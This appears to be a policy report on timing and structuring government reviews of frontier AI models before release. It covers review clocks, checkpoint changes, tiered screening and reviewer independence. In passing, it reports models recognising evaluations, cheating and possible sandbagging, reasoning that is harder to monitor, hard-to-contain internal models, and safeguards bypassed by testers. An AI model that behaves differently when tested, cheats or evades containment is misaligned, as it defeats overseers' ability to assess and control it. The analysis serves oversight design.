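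A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 brought up that it might be in a test in only 2.3 percent of interactions, less often than two earlier Claude models. But when the testers asked it whether a single interaction was a test, it recognised the test 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent or less for the earlier models.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures both how readily a model treats a situation as a test and how well it can tell tests from real use. UK AISI later made its tests more realistic, and Mythos 5 almost never mentioned being tested. It could still tell tests from real use when asked, and the new methods barely reduced that ability. The methods also relied on technical data that Anthropic doesn't give ordinary customers, so a tester with only ordinary access could not have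 used them, even with more time.

The problem has continued with newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

Testers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6, although it behaved better in most of the company's alignment tests. In December, UK AISI reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee and that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. Testers who can't rely on the reasoning have to spend more time examining the model's actions.

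Older tests are also becoming too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. A reviewer that discovers this problem on the first day of a 21-day window may spend much of that time building a replacement test.

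More time would not solve every problem. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6's misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would have to find out whether the model had improved or learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible in a traditional pre-release test, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

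### How far can automation help?

AI can do some of the testers' work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5 ran about 2,900 investigations, far more than a small team could conduct by hand in a few weeks.

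If automation halved the time for the automated tests and the long agent tasks in the Heron schedule, both would fit into the 21-day window. But the expert probing would still be incomplete, and the trial would still take 25 working days.

Automated testers can also miss what people find. Anthropic built an AI attacker that got Claude Opus 4.8 to complete 57 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent. UK AISI's experts, using manual and automated methods, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards within hours. The teams set different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reviewer who saw only the automated result could have been too confident in the safeguards.

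AI graders need checking too. Anthropic asked several models to score an AI agent's behaviour, sometimes telling them that Claude had written the transcript. Two of the smaller Claude models gave noticeably more lenient scores when told this. For two larger ones, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The bias can therefore be small, but a reviewer would have to measure it for each new grader. METR's automated review also depended on GPT-5's readable reasoning, and such reasoning is less dependable in newer models.

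### Four models in seven weeks

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a reviewer who took 30 days for each model would usually be testing two Google models at once.

Launches by other developers add to testers' workload. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. In late June, CAISI was probably checking Fable 5's new safeguards while it tested GPT-5.6. An unexpected problem with one model can therefore take experts away from another, even if both developers provided access on time.

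When testers are short of time, they can rely more on the developer's own evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR based its preliminary assessment mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It also ran a small number of its own evaluations in ten business days, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Using Anthropic's information let METR consider far more evidence than it could have produced itself, but it had to take much of that information on trust.

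The alternative is to hire enough testers for the busiest weeks. If three developers released models at Google's autumn pace and each model got a 30-day review, about six reviews would be under way at any time. With three teams per review, as in the Heron schedule, the reviewer would need 18 teams.

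## When should the clock start, and what if the model changes?

A 45-day review can give testers from 30 to 52 days with a model, depending on which event starts the clock. Testers also lose time if the developer replaces the model partway through.

### Four starting points

Suppose Alder tells the reviewer on 4 January 2027 that it intends to release Heron. On 19 January, Alder gives testers a working model and files its papers, which the reviewer accepts as complete on 26 January. Alder still plans to launch on 8 March.

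| Clock starts with | Start | Decision due | Days testers have had the model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent | 4 January | 18 February | 30 |
| First access to a working model | 19 January | 5 March | 45 |
| Acceptance of a complete file | 26 January | 12 March | 52 |
| 45 days counted back from release | 22 January | 8 March | 48 |

A notice takes almost no effort to send, so if it started the clock, Alder could send one before Heron was ready and let much of the review period run out. If Alder then withheld the model until 6 February, testers would have 12 days. A notice works better as a separate duty, like the EU's two-week notification, which alerts officials without starting a deadline for a decision.

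Access to a working model is harder to fake, but the law has to define "working". Alder could provide an early checkpoint, or let testers ask only a few questions an hour. Warner's S. 5061 closes some of these gaps by requiring the weights, configuration files and software needed to run the model. If testers have to use the developer's computers instead, the clock could start once they complete an agreed set of sample tasks at an agreed speed.

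Starting the clock only once the application is complete, as the NRC does when it dockets an application, protects the reviewer from incomplete applications. But the reviewer can then put off the deadline indefinitely by refusing to accept the application as complete.

Counting the review period back from release lets the developer set the date. Executive Order 14409 counts back from the date the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, and S. 5061 counts back from the model's entry into commerce. The access rules in S. 5061 include no completeness check, no way to pause the clock, and no provision for updated versions. Alder could hand over one checkpoint 21 days before launch, release a better one, and argue that both were Heron. Counting back is also a poor fit for an approval requirement, because the launch date would depend on a decision whose deadline depended on the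 launch date.

### Completeness checks and pauses

California's Permit Streamlining Act, which covers building projects, limits how much an agency can stall by calling an application incomplete. A local agency has 30 days to say whether an application is complete, and if it says nothing, the application counts as complete. If something is missing, the agency must list every gap and cannot add new items when the applicant resubmits.

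Thirty days would be far too long for an AI model, but five working days might be enough to check a file against a published list. The reviewer would also need to be able to reopen the question if Alder's file turned out to be false. Otherwise, Alder might send a thin application in a busy week and hope nobody noticed.

Requests for information raise the same problem later in the review. If each request stops the clock until the developer answers, three requests that each take ten days to answer extend a 45-day review to 75 days. But if the clock keeps running, Alder can answer slowly and leave the reviewer to decide without the evidence.

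The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new drug. Its main pause is scheduled for day 120, when it stops the clock while the company answers a combined list of questions. A reviewer of frontier AI could send its list on day 15 of a 45-day review. Later questions would stop the clock only if testing had revealed a danger that the developer's file left out. Testers should keep their access during a pause, since they can continue testing the safeguards while the developer prepares, for example, an answer about training data.

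### Which event must the review precede?

Public release is the easiest trigger to enforce because everyone can see it, but a clock tied to it would never start for a model that the company uses only internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

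In the Hugging Face hack, an unreleased model caused harm outside the organization that developed it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The gap between internal use and release may also be growing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. The pause is a reasonable precaution against misuse by customers, but Anthropic's own staff could still be using an unreleased model.

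Release to selected partners is an earlier trigger and still fairly easy to observe. It would require review before a security firm or large customer could misuse the model, but it would not cover the developer's own use. Reviewers would also have to decide before they could learn from the partners' experience.

Amodei would start the clock earlier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls, because so little is known about how to measure these risks.

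Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is narrower, because it covers only the use of a much stronger model to build its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals. This use of models matters because, according to a METR finding reported in the same article, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

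Anthropic's 14 days begin when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). But training has no obvious end. If Alder adopted the same rule, its researchers could use a promising checkpoint before the clock started, while another team kept training it. Alder could also improve Heron in small steps, none of which made it "significantly" more capable. It might be better to start the clock at a logged event, such as the first time anyone outside the testing team can use the checkpoint.

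Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that safety and security staff can use the model during Anthropic's 14-day wait. The exemption makes sense because the wait would otherwise delay work to make the model safer. It also needs policing, because an engineer who fixes a fault in the training software may improve both safety and capability.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait before using each new model in research would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting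 model, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland's also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

Häggström calls 14 days inadequate and wants companies to stop instead. The wait does look like a weak way to slow the whole field, but it is more promising as time for a review, because testers could examine the new model while the developer continued its research on the old one.

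A full 45-day review before any employee could use a model would be hard to justify, because developers learn much of what they know about a model's faults by using it internally. A law could require a short check before wide internal deployment and a full review before release to partners or the public. The short check would depend on access logs or embedded evaluators.

### What counts as a change?

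Further training changes a model's weights. The reviewer can detect this by recording a cryptographic hash of the reviewed version, a short code calculated from its weights, and comparing it with the hash of the version Alder releases. If even one weight differs, the hashes won't match.

But Alder can make Heron more dangerous without touching its weights:

- **Safeguards:** Alder could loosen a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests, and let some harmful ones through.
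- **System prompt:** These are standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A new version might tell Heron to refuse less often.
- **Tools:** A model that can only write text might describe an attack, while one that can run commands might carry it out.
- **Reasoning settings:** Heron may solve a harder problem if Alder lets it reason for an hour instead of a minute.

The reviewer therefore needs a record of the whole system, including the largest reasoning allowance any customer can buy. The EU code by Samwald and colleagues similarly lists user access, tools and the computing power used to generate answers among the possible triggers for lighter tests during a model's life.

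Some changes make a model safer. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable blocked a known attack, and a rule that treated every change as suspicious would have discouraged the company from adding it.

### Three rules for changing an approved product

*Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets the operator of a licensed reactor make some changes without asking the NRC. The operator needs a licence amendment if a change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four criteria cover more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident the operator has already analysed, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. Two cover new kinds of accident and malfunctions with new results. The last two cover altering a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material and departing from the approved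 method of analysis.

The operator applies this test itself. If it decides no amendment is needed, it must keep a record of why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If an amendment is needed, the *Issuance of amendment* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the NRC to be guided by the considerations that govern initial licences.

Two of the criteria would transfer well to AI. A new dangerous ability in a model resembles a new kind of accident in a reactor, and the limit on changing methods would stop Alder from switching to an easier test and reporting that nothing had changed. The "more than minimal" criterion is harder to apply. A reactor operator can compare a change with a detailed safety analysis, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a frontier model will help with a serious attack.

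Self-classification can also go wrong. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant after deciding under 50.59 that the main design changes needed no license amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows the maker of an AI medical device to include a plan for future changes in its application. The plan contains the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorised the plan,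 the company can make the covered changes without a new application for each. Other changes can still require a new application.

For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner. The company could release the update if its accuracy stayed above an agreed level. This works because the software does one task and doctors can check its answers. But Heron has thousands of uses, and training meant to improve its coding could also make it better at hacking.

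The EU code has no approval step, but Measure 7.6 requires a developer that has signed the code to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for reasoning. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed model on the market. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

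Samwald and colleagues let developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. This saves work, but the developer decides which parts those are and has an incentive to avoid delaying its launch.

### A better checkpoint on day 30

Suppose Heron's 45-day review starts on 22 January 2027, with a decision due on 8 March. On 21 February, day 30, Alder produces a checkpoint that is noticeably better at writing software and wants to release it instead.

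In the hypothetical testing schedule used earlier for a 45-day window, the reviewer has used 20 of its 30 working days. It has finished the automated tests, expert probing, long agent tasks and retest of repaired safeguards. It is about halfway through the new tests for an unexpected ability, and has reserved the last five days for its report.

| Treatment | What Alder must supply | What the reviewer does | Decision |
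|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | A complete new file | Repeats every test | 7 April |
| Differences only | A record of every change, and both checkpoints for comparison | Repeats the tests most likely to be affected | About 10 March |
| Pre-agreed range | Results from agreed tests, showing that the checkpoint is within every limit | Confirms the results and finishes its remaining work | 8 March |

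A full restart gives the public the most reliable assessment of the new checkpoint, but delays Alder by 30 days. Alder would probably release the old checkpoint on 8 March and submit the new one later as an update. That is harmless if the new version only writes better software, but if it also fixes a dangerous fault, the rule gives Alder a reason to release the model that still has the fault.

For a review of the differences, Alder would have to disclose the additional training data, the training method and any changes to safeguards or tools. The reviewer's three teams could then share the work. One would spend eight working days repeating the long agent tasks, another would spend eight on the new tests, and the third would spend three on the automated tests and five on the safeguards. The report would take five more days, so the reviewer would finish on 10 March, two days after the planned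 launch.

This timetable assumes that Alder's safeguards are unchanged and that the tests reveal nothing else. If the new checkpoint performs much better at hacking, the reviewer should be able to restart the full review instead of only comparing the checkpoints. The reviewer should also rerun a few tests that Alder's account of the changes gives no reason to repeat, in case that account is incomplete.

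A pre-agreed range requires the most work before 22 January. The plan might allow more training on software, but not new tools or longer reasoning. It might let scores on the reviewer's hacking and biology tests rise by up to three percentage points, and require the safeguards to block at least as many harmful requests as before. A checkpoint that scored two points higher on hacking would stay on schedule, while one that scored eight points higher would need a review of the differences or a restart.

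Alder has an interest in reporting that its checkpoint is inside the range, so the reviewer would have to rerun the automated tests, which takes three working days. Even accurate scores could mislead if the model recognised the tests. Pre-agreed ranges are therefore safer for tighter safeguards or small prompt changes than for new weights, whose effects are harder to predict.

Alder could still wear the reviewer down by sending another checkpoint on day 40. Limiting developers to one replacement per review, with an exception for urgent safety fixes, would let the testers finish their work on a model that stayed the same.

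## Which models should get a shorter review?

A small agency can examine a few models thoroughly only if it clears most of the others within days. In the hypothetical testing schedule for Heron, a full review takes 35 working days. One team could handle the first five days, which cover setting up access and running automated tests. The other 30 days need three teams, so each full review takes 19 team-weeks.

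An agency with six teams and 48 working weeks has 288 team-weeks a year. If developers submitted 60 models, reviewing them all in full would take 1,140 team-weeks, a year's work for about 24 teams. But if 40 models passed after the first week, 12 needed two more weeks from two teams, and only eight had the full review, the total would drop to 252 team-weeks.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) instead recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If all of this testing were equally thorough, California would need far more testers than any government now employs.

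### Training compute

The amount of computing used in training is the easiest way to sort models, because a developer knows it before training starts, but it is becoming less reliable. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. Those models would fall outside Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which applies to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

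Counting the later stages of training would not bring these models back in, since the figure already includes those stages, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on that post thinks Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10²⁶. The threshold might therefore cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss other frontier models.

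Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure, would cover more models. David Sacks objects that this would burden small developers whose models are far from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Kaplan says most Claude models are within a factor of ten of that cutoff, so it is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggests.

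Any fixed threshold also needs updating as training becomes more efficient. An early version of California's frontier law would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced that power with an annual report recommending changes, so an outdated threshold stays in force until they pass a new law.

Pretraining loss is a possible alternative. It measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values it as a research tool but considers it inadequate as the only limit. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well, can raise its abilities without changing its pretraining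 loss. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

### Developer size

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A test based on company spending would therefore cover Anthropic even if each of its models used little computing.

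California already bases its requirements on both developer size and compute. According to the National Law Review, only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for "large" from $100 million to $500 million after opponents complained.

Company size is a poor guide to how much review a particular model needs, though. A large company may release a small translation model that needs no expert testing, while a start-up may turn someone else's open weights into a capable hacking tool. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* would deal with the case of the large company by adding a capability requirement to its tests of valuation, spending and staff.

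### How do you know a model is dangerous before testing it?

Measured capability is closest to what reviewers care about, but using it to decide which models need testing is circular, because someone has to test a model to measure its capability. If the threshold depended on a trial with people, the reviewer would have to finish the slowest part of a full review before deciding whether to begin one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a simulated biological attack as an example of such a trial.

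A short screening test avoids this by giving a rough answer first. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's methods, explains how to estimate a model's overall capability from only some of the available benchmarks. The method, item response theory, puts benchmark difficulty and model capability on the same scale. In a common version, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If D is 4 and a is 1, a score of 73 percent implies a capability of about 5.

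The screen needs separate tests for hacking, biology and other hazards as well as an overall score, because a model trained mainly on virology might do poorly at law and coding but be very good at designing pathogens. A deeper problem with overall scores, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so a five-point rise may mean much more at one level than at another. A screen can partly avoid this by checking only whether a new model scores above one that reviewers have already examined, since that requires only a ranking.

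Capability thresholds also leave room for judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research, based on its expectations of future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a law would have to specify whether the threshold applied to the model or the company.

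In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that compute should be used to screen models, not to define risk. She proposes publishing the criteria that trigger a review and keeping the detailed tests classified, as export rules have long done for encryption. A developer could then predict, before training ended, whether its model would need a review, which developers cannot do under the NSA's classified threshold.

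### Medical devices and their ancestors

Most medical devices that need FDA clearance in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, and usually does not need to run a clinical trial. In 1996 the Supreme Court cited an average of 20 hours for a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 for a full one.

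Its weakness is that small differences can accumulate. Each cleared device can become the predicate for the next, so a new product may have little in common with anything the FDA has examined closely. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL metal hip, which the company recalled in 2010, through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some were designs that manufacturers had abandoned. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the route generally did not assess safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

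Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen found that 80 of 113 serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices. That share does not show that a 510(k) device is more likely to fail than a fully approved one, because the FDA clears thousands of devices through 510(k) each year and fully approves only a few dozen.

Kadakia and colleagues provided better evidence about chains in *JAMA* in 2023. Among 127 seriously recalled devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 had relied on a predicate that also had a serious recall. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as matched devices. Some of the difference may arise because some technologies are hard to make safe, but a regulator could still refuse to accept a recalled product as a reference.

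### Accelerated approval and short declarations

The FDA's accelerated approval route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must later confirm that patients benefit. Companies have often been slow to do so. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had trials running past their original completion dates. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the drug until 2023.

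Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. For hosted models, an AI law could go further and make a quick clearance expire unless the developer completed the remaining tests by a fixed date.

Since 2018, CFIUS, the committee that checks foreign investments, has let investors seek a shorter review by filing a declaration of about five pages instead of a full notice. The committee then has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice or say that it cannot reach a conclusion. It cleared 73 percent of declarations in 2021, 58 percent in 2022 and 76 percent in 2023. An investor whose declaration is not cleared has to start the longer process from the beginning, so trying the shorter review first can add a month. A reviewer of AI models could avoid this delay by counting the short review as the first week of the full review.

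### Similar or safer models in the EU code

The EU's code of practice already allows a shorter review for models that resemble a reference model. A developer normally has to bring in independent outside evaluators, but it can skip them for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model. The developer must expect no materially different ways for the harm to happen, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

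The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the code was published. If the AI Office interprets "full" strictly, the first condition should prevent the long chains of predicates seen in medical devices. The second condition resembles the 510(k) rule that accepts devices sold before 1976 as predicates. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped.

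The developer also has to know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards, so in practice it will usually have to choose one of its own models. Because the developer makes the comparison itself, an optimistic company could avoid review by the outside evaluators who might have corrected it.

### A three-tier route

A law could combine these methods by using easily observed facts to decide which models are reviewed and test results to decide how long each review lasts. A developer would submit any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or any new model if the company spent over $500 million a year on AI. Developers of models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations would run a free public test, which takes about a day, and submit any model that scored above a published threshold.

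| Tier | Which models | Reviewer's work | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | No hazard score above a fully reviewed reference model, with equivalent safeguards, tools and access | Automated tests, some of them secret | 5 working days |
| Targeted review | A higher score on one hazard, or a significant change to safeguards or tools | Expert testing of that hazard or change | 15 working days |
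| Full review | Higher scores on several hazards, a new dangerous ability, or open weights near the mark for a full review | All the tests, including a trial with people | 35 working days |

Every model would begin with the screen. This would not lengthen a full review, because the trial with people takes the longest and can start on the sixth day.

**A small update.** After Heron's full review and release, Alder retrains it to work better with spreadsheets. California's vetoed 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have ignored fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, even if it made a model better at hacking. Under the three-tier route, the reviewer runs the screen, finds that no hazard score has risen and clears the update within five working days. The reviewer compares the update with the version of Heron that had the full review, not the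 latest version. Otherwise, ten updates that each added two points to the hacking score could raise it by 20 without a targeted review.

**A cheap model just under the threshold.** Birch, a start-up, trains a model called Wren with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Neither the compute nor the spending is high enough to require a review, but Wren passes the published mark on the public hacking test, so Birch has to submit it. On the reviewer's own hacking screen, Wren scores higher than the reference model but two points below the mark for a full review. Wren therefore gets a targeted review, and Birch can offer it as a hosted service after 15 working days.

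Now suppose Birch wants to publish Wren's weights. The screen's margin of error is three points, so Wren's true score may be above the mark for a full review. Users could also remove its safeguards and train it further on hacking. The reviewer therefore takes the full 35 days and tests a version with both changes. Birch waits four weeks longer than it would for a hosted release, which is a real burden for a small company, but nobody could correct a mistake once the weights were public.

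### Gaming and incumbents

Developers will try to get into the fastest tier. They could stop training just below a compute threshold, prepare a model for the public test, or choose a flattering reference. Using several entry criteria makes it harder to qualify by limiting compute, and secret questions make it harder to prepare for the test. The reviewer, not the developer, should choose the reference. The reviewer could also randomly pick two of the 40 models that passed the screen for a full review, which would use up the remaining 36 team-weeks in the earlier example. Two full reviews a year would miss most cheating, so the penalty for false test results would have to be large.

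A harder objection to answer is that safety rules favour incumbents, which can more easily afford to comply. Secrecy adds to that advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish its review framework, which few smaller or open-source developers had been able to preview. Resemblance rules can favour incumbents too, because Alder can compare its next model with Heron, while Birch has no reviewed model of its own.

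Without tiers, however, Birch would face the full wait even for a harmless model. A public reviewer can also compare Birch's model with Alder's, since it has test results for both and does not need to show either company the other's secrets. The EU code makes this comparison difficult. Free tests and published criteria would lower the fixed costs. Birch would still wait longer if Wren had an unusual design that made comparison with Heron unreliable. Exempting small companies would remove that wait, but it would also let a dangerous model through if one of them made it.

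## How can a reviewer be protected from the executive?

A reviewer that chooses the reference models and sets the marks decides whether a company waits five days or 35. A president who controls the reviewer could therefore speed up a friend's model or hold back a critic's. Congress used to guard against this kind of interference with for-cause removal protection. After a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, that protection would almost certainly fail for a new body with the power to block models.

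### Six ways to steer a reviewer

The table lists the main ways a president or minister could influence the review of Heron and the best safeguard in US law against each.

| Method | What could happen | Best safeguard | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president picks someone who has promised a result | Senate confirmation and required qualifications | Moderate, since acting officials can serve for months without a vote |
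| Dismissal | The president fires the reviewer the day before the decision | For-cause removal protection | Very weak since June 2026 |
| Budget | The White House cuts off money for one kind of test | Funding fixed by law for several years | Moderate |
| Review of rules | The White House delays or rewrites the test criteria | Criteria in the statute itself | Strong, but slow to update |
| Direct orders | An aide tells the reviewer to hold Heron back | Written reasons that a court can check | Moderate |
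| Classified information | Officials deny a reviewer clearance or withhold evidence | A judge who can see the evidence | Moderate |

The power to dismiss a reviewer makes the executive's other methods of control more effective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not need an annual vote in Congress. But in early 2025 its acting director, who was also Trump's budget chief, requested no money from the Federal Reserve.

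The executive can use security clearances to remove a reviewer indirectly. Under Warner's S. 5061, members of the AI Risk Board would lose their seats if they were denied a clearance or if the Commerce Secretary decided to restrict their access to classified information. The secretary would have to make that decision within 60 days of a member's first appointment, but the bill lists no grounds for it. The board's chair would nominate a replacement and the other members would vote, so the secretary would not control who filled the seat.

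### Humphrey's Executor and the order of February 2025

President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the law required. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt because it considered the commission's work closer to that of a legislature or court than to that of the executive. Congress later protected the members of dozens of commissions, including the NRC. The usual wording allows dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

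In February 2025 Trump ordered these independent agencies to accept closer White House supervision. The order (Federal Register, 2025) requires them to submit significant rules to a White House office before publication. The president's budget director sets performance standards for the agencies' leaders and can stop the agencies spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows. Agency staff must follow the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

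An AI commission would have to submit a rule defining dangerous capabilities for White House review, but not its decision on Heron, because that decision is not a rule. The budget director could still try to stop the commission from paying for a particular test. If the attorney general read "imminent catastrophic risk" broadly, the commission's lawyers would have to adopt that reading.

### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

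On 13 June 2025, three weeks after ordering the NRC to speed up its reviews, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the agency's five commissioners, whose term ran until 2029. Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020, according to *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership* (Behr, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that no president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency's creation in 1975.

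The White House fired Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a two-sentence email that gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that a spokeswoman later said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said Trump had acted "without cause".

The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, warned that arbitrary dismissals could delay the expansion of nuclear power. The NRC's review of TerraPower's reactor does not support this warning, since the staff still finished their safety evaluation on schedule. It is harder to tell whether the dismissal made the remaining commissioners less willing to oppose the president, because a commissioner who changes a vote to keep the job has no reason to admit it.

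### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump had also dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Court held that FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal was unconstitutional, because the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf.

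Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The FTC did so by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

An AI commission that could approve or block Heron would plainly be using executive power against Alder. Congress could still create the commission and give its members fixed terms, but the president could dismiss them at any time.

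The Federal Reserve is an exception, but an AI commission could hardly claim the same exception. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court left in place an order keeping Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while her case continues. Ballotpedia puts the vote at 5–4. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow, because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook answer the charges. In *Slaughter*, Roberts linked the Federal Reserve's possible special status to the national banks of the early republic, a history that AI regulation lacks.

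### What can Congress still protect?

A body that only investigates and informs might still qualify for protection. Roberts cited an earlier ruling that distinguished such work from the power to sue. Congress could therefore try to protect a testing body that reports to it and leave decisions about release to an ordinary official. The Government Accountability Office already works somewhat like this, since the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the testing body would probably have to rely on developers' consent or another agency's orders to get models, because forcing Alder to hand over Heron, for example, would be exercising power against a private company.

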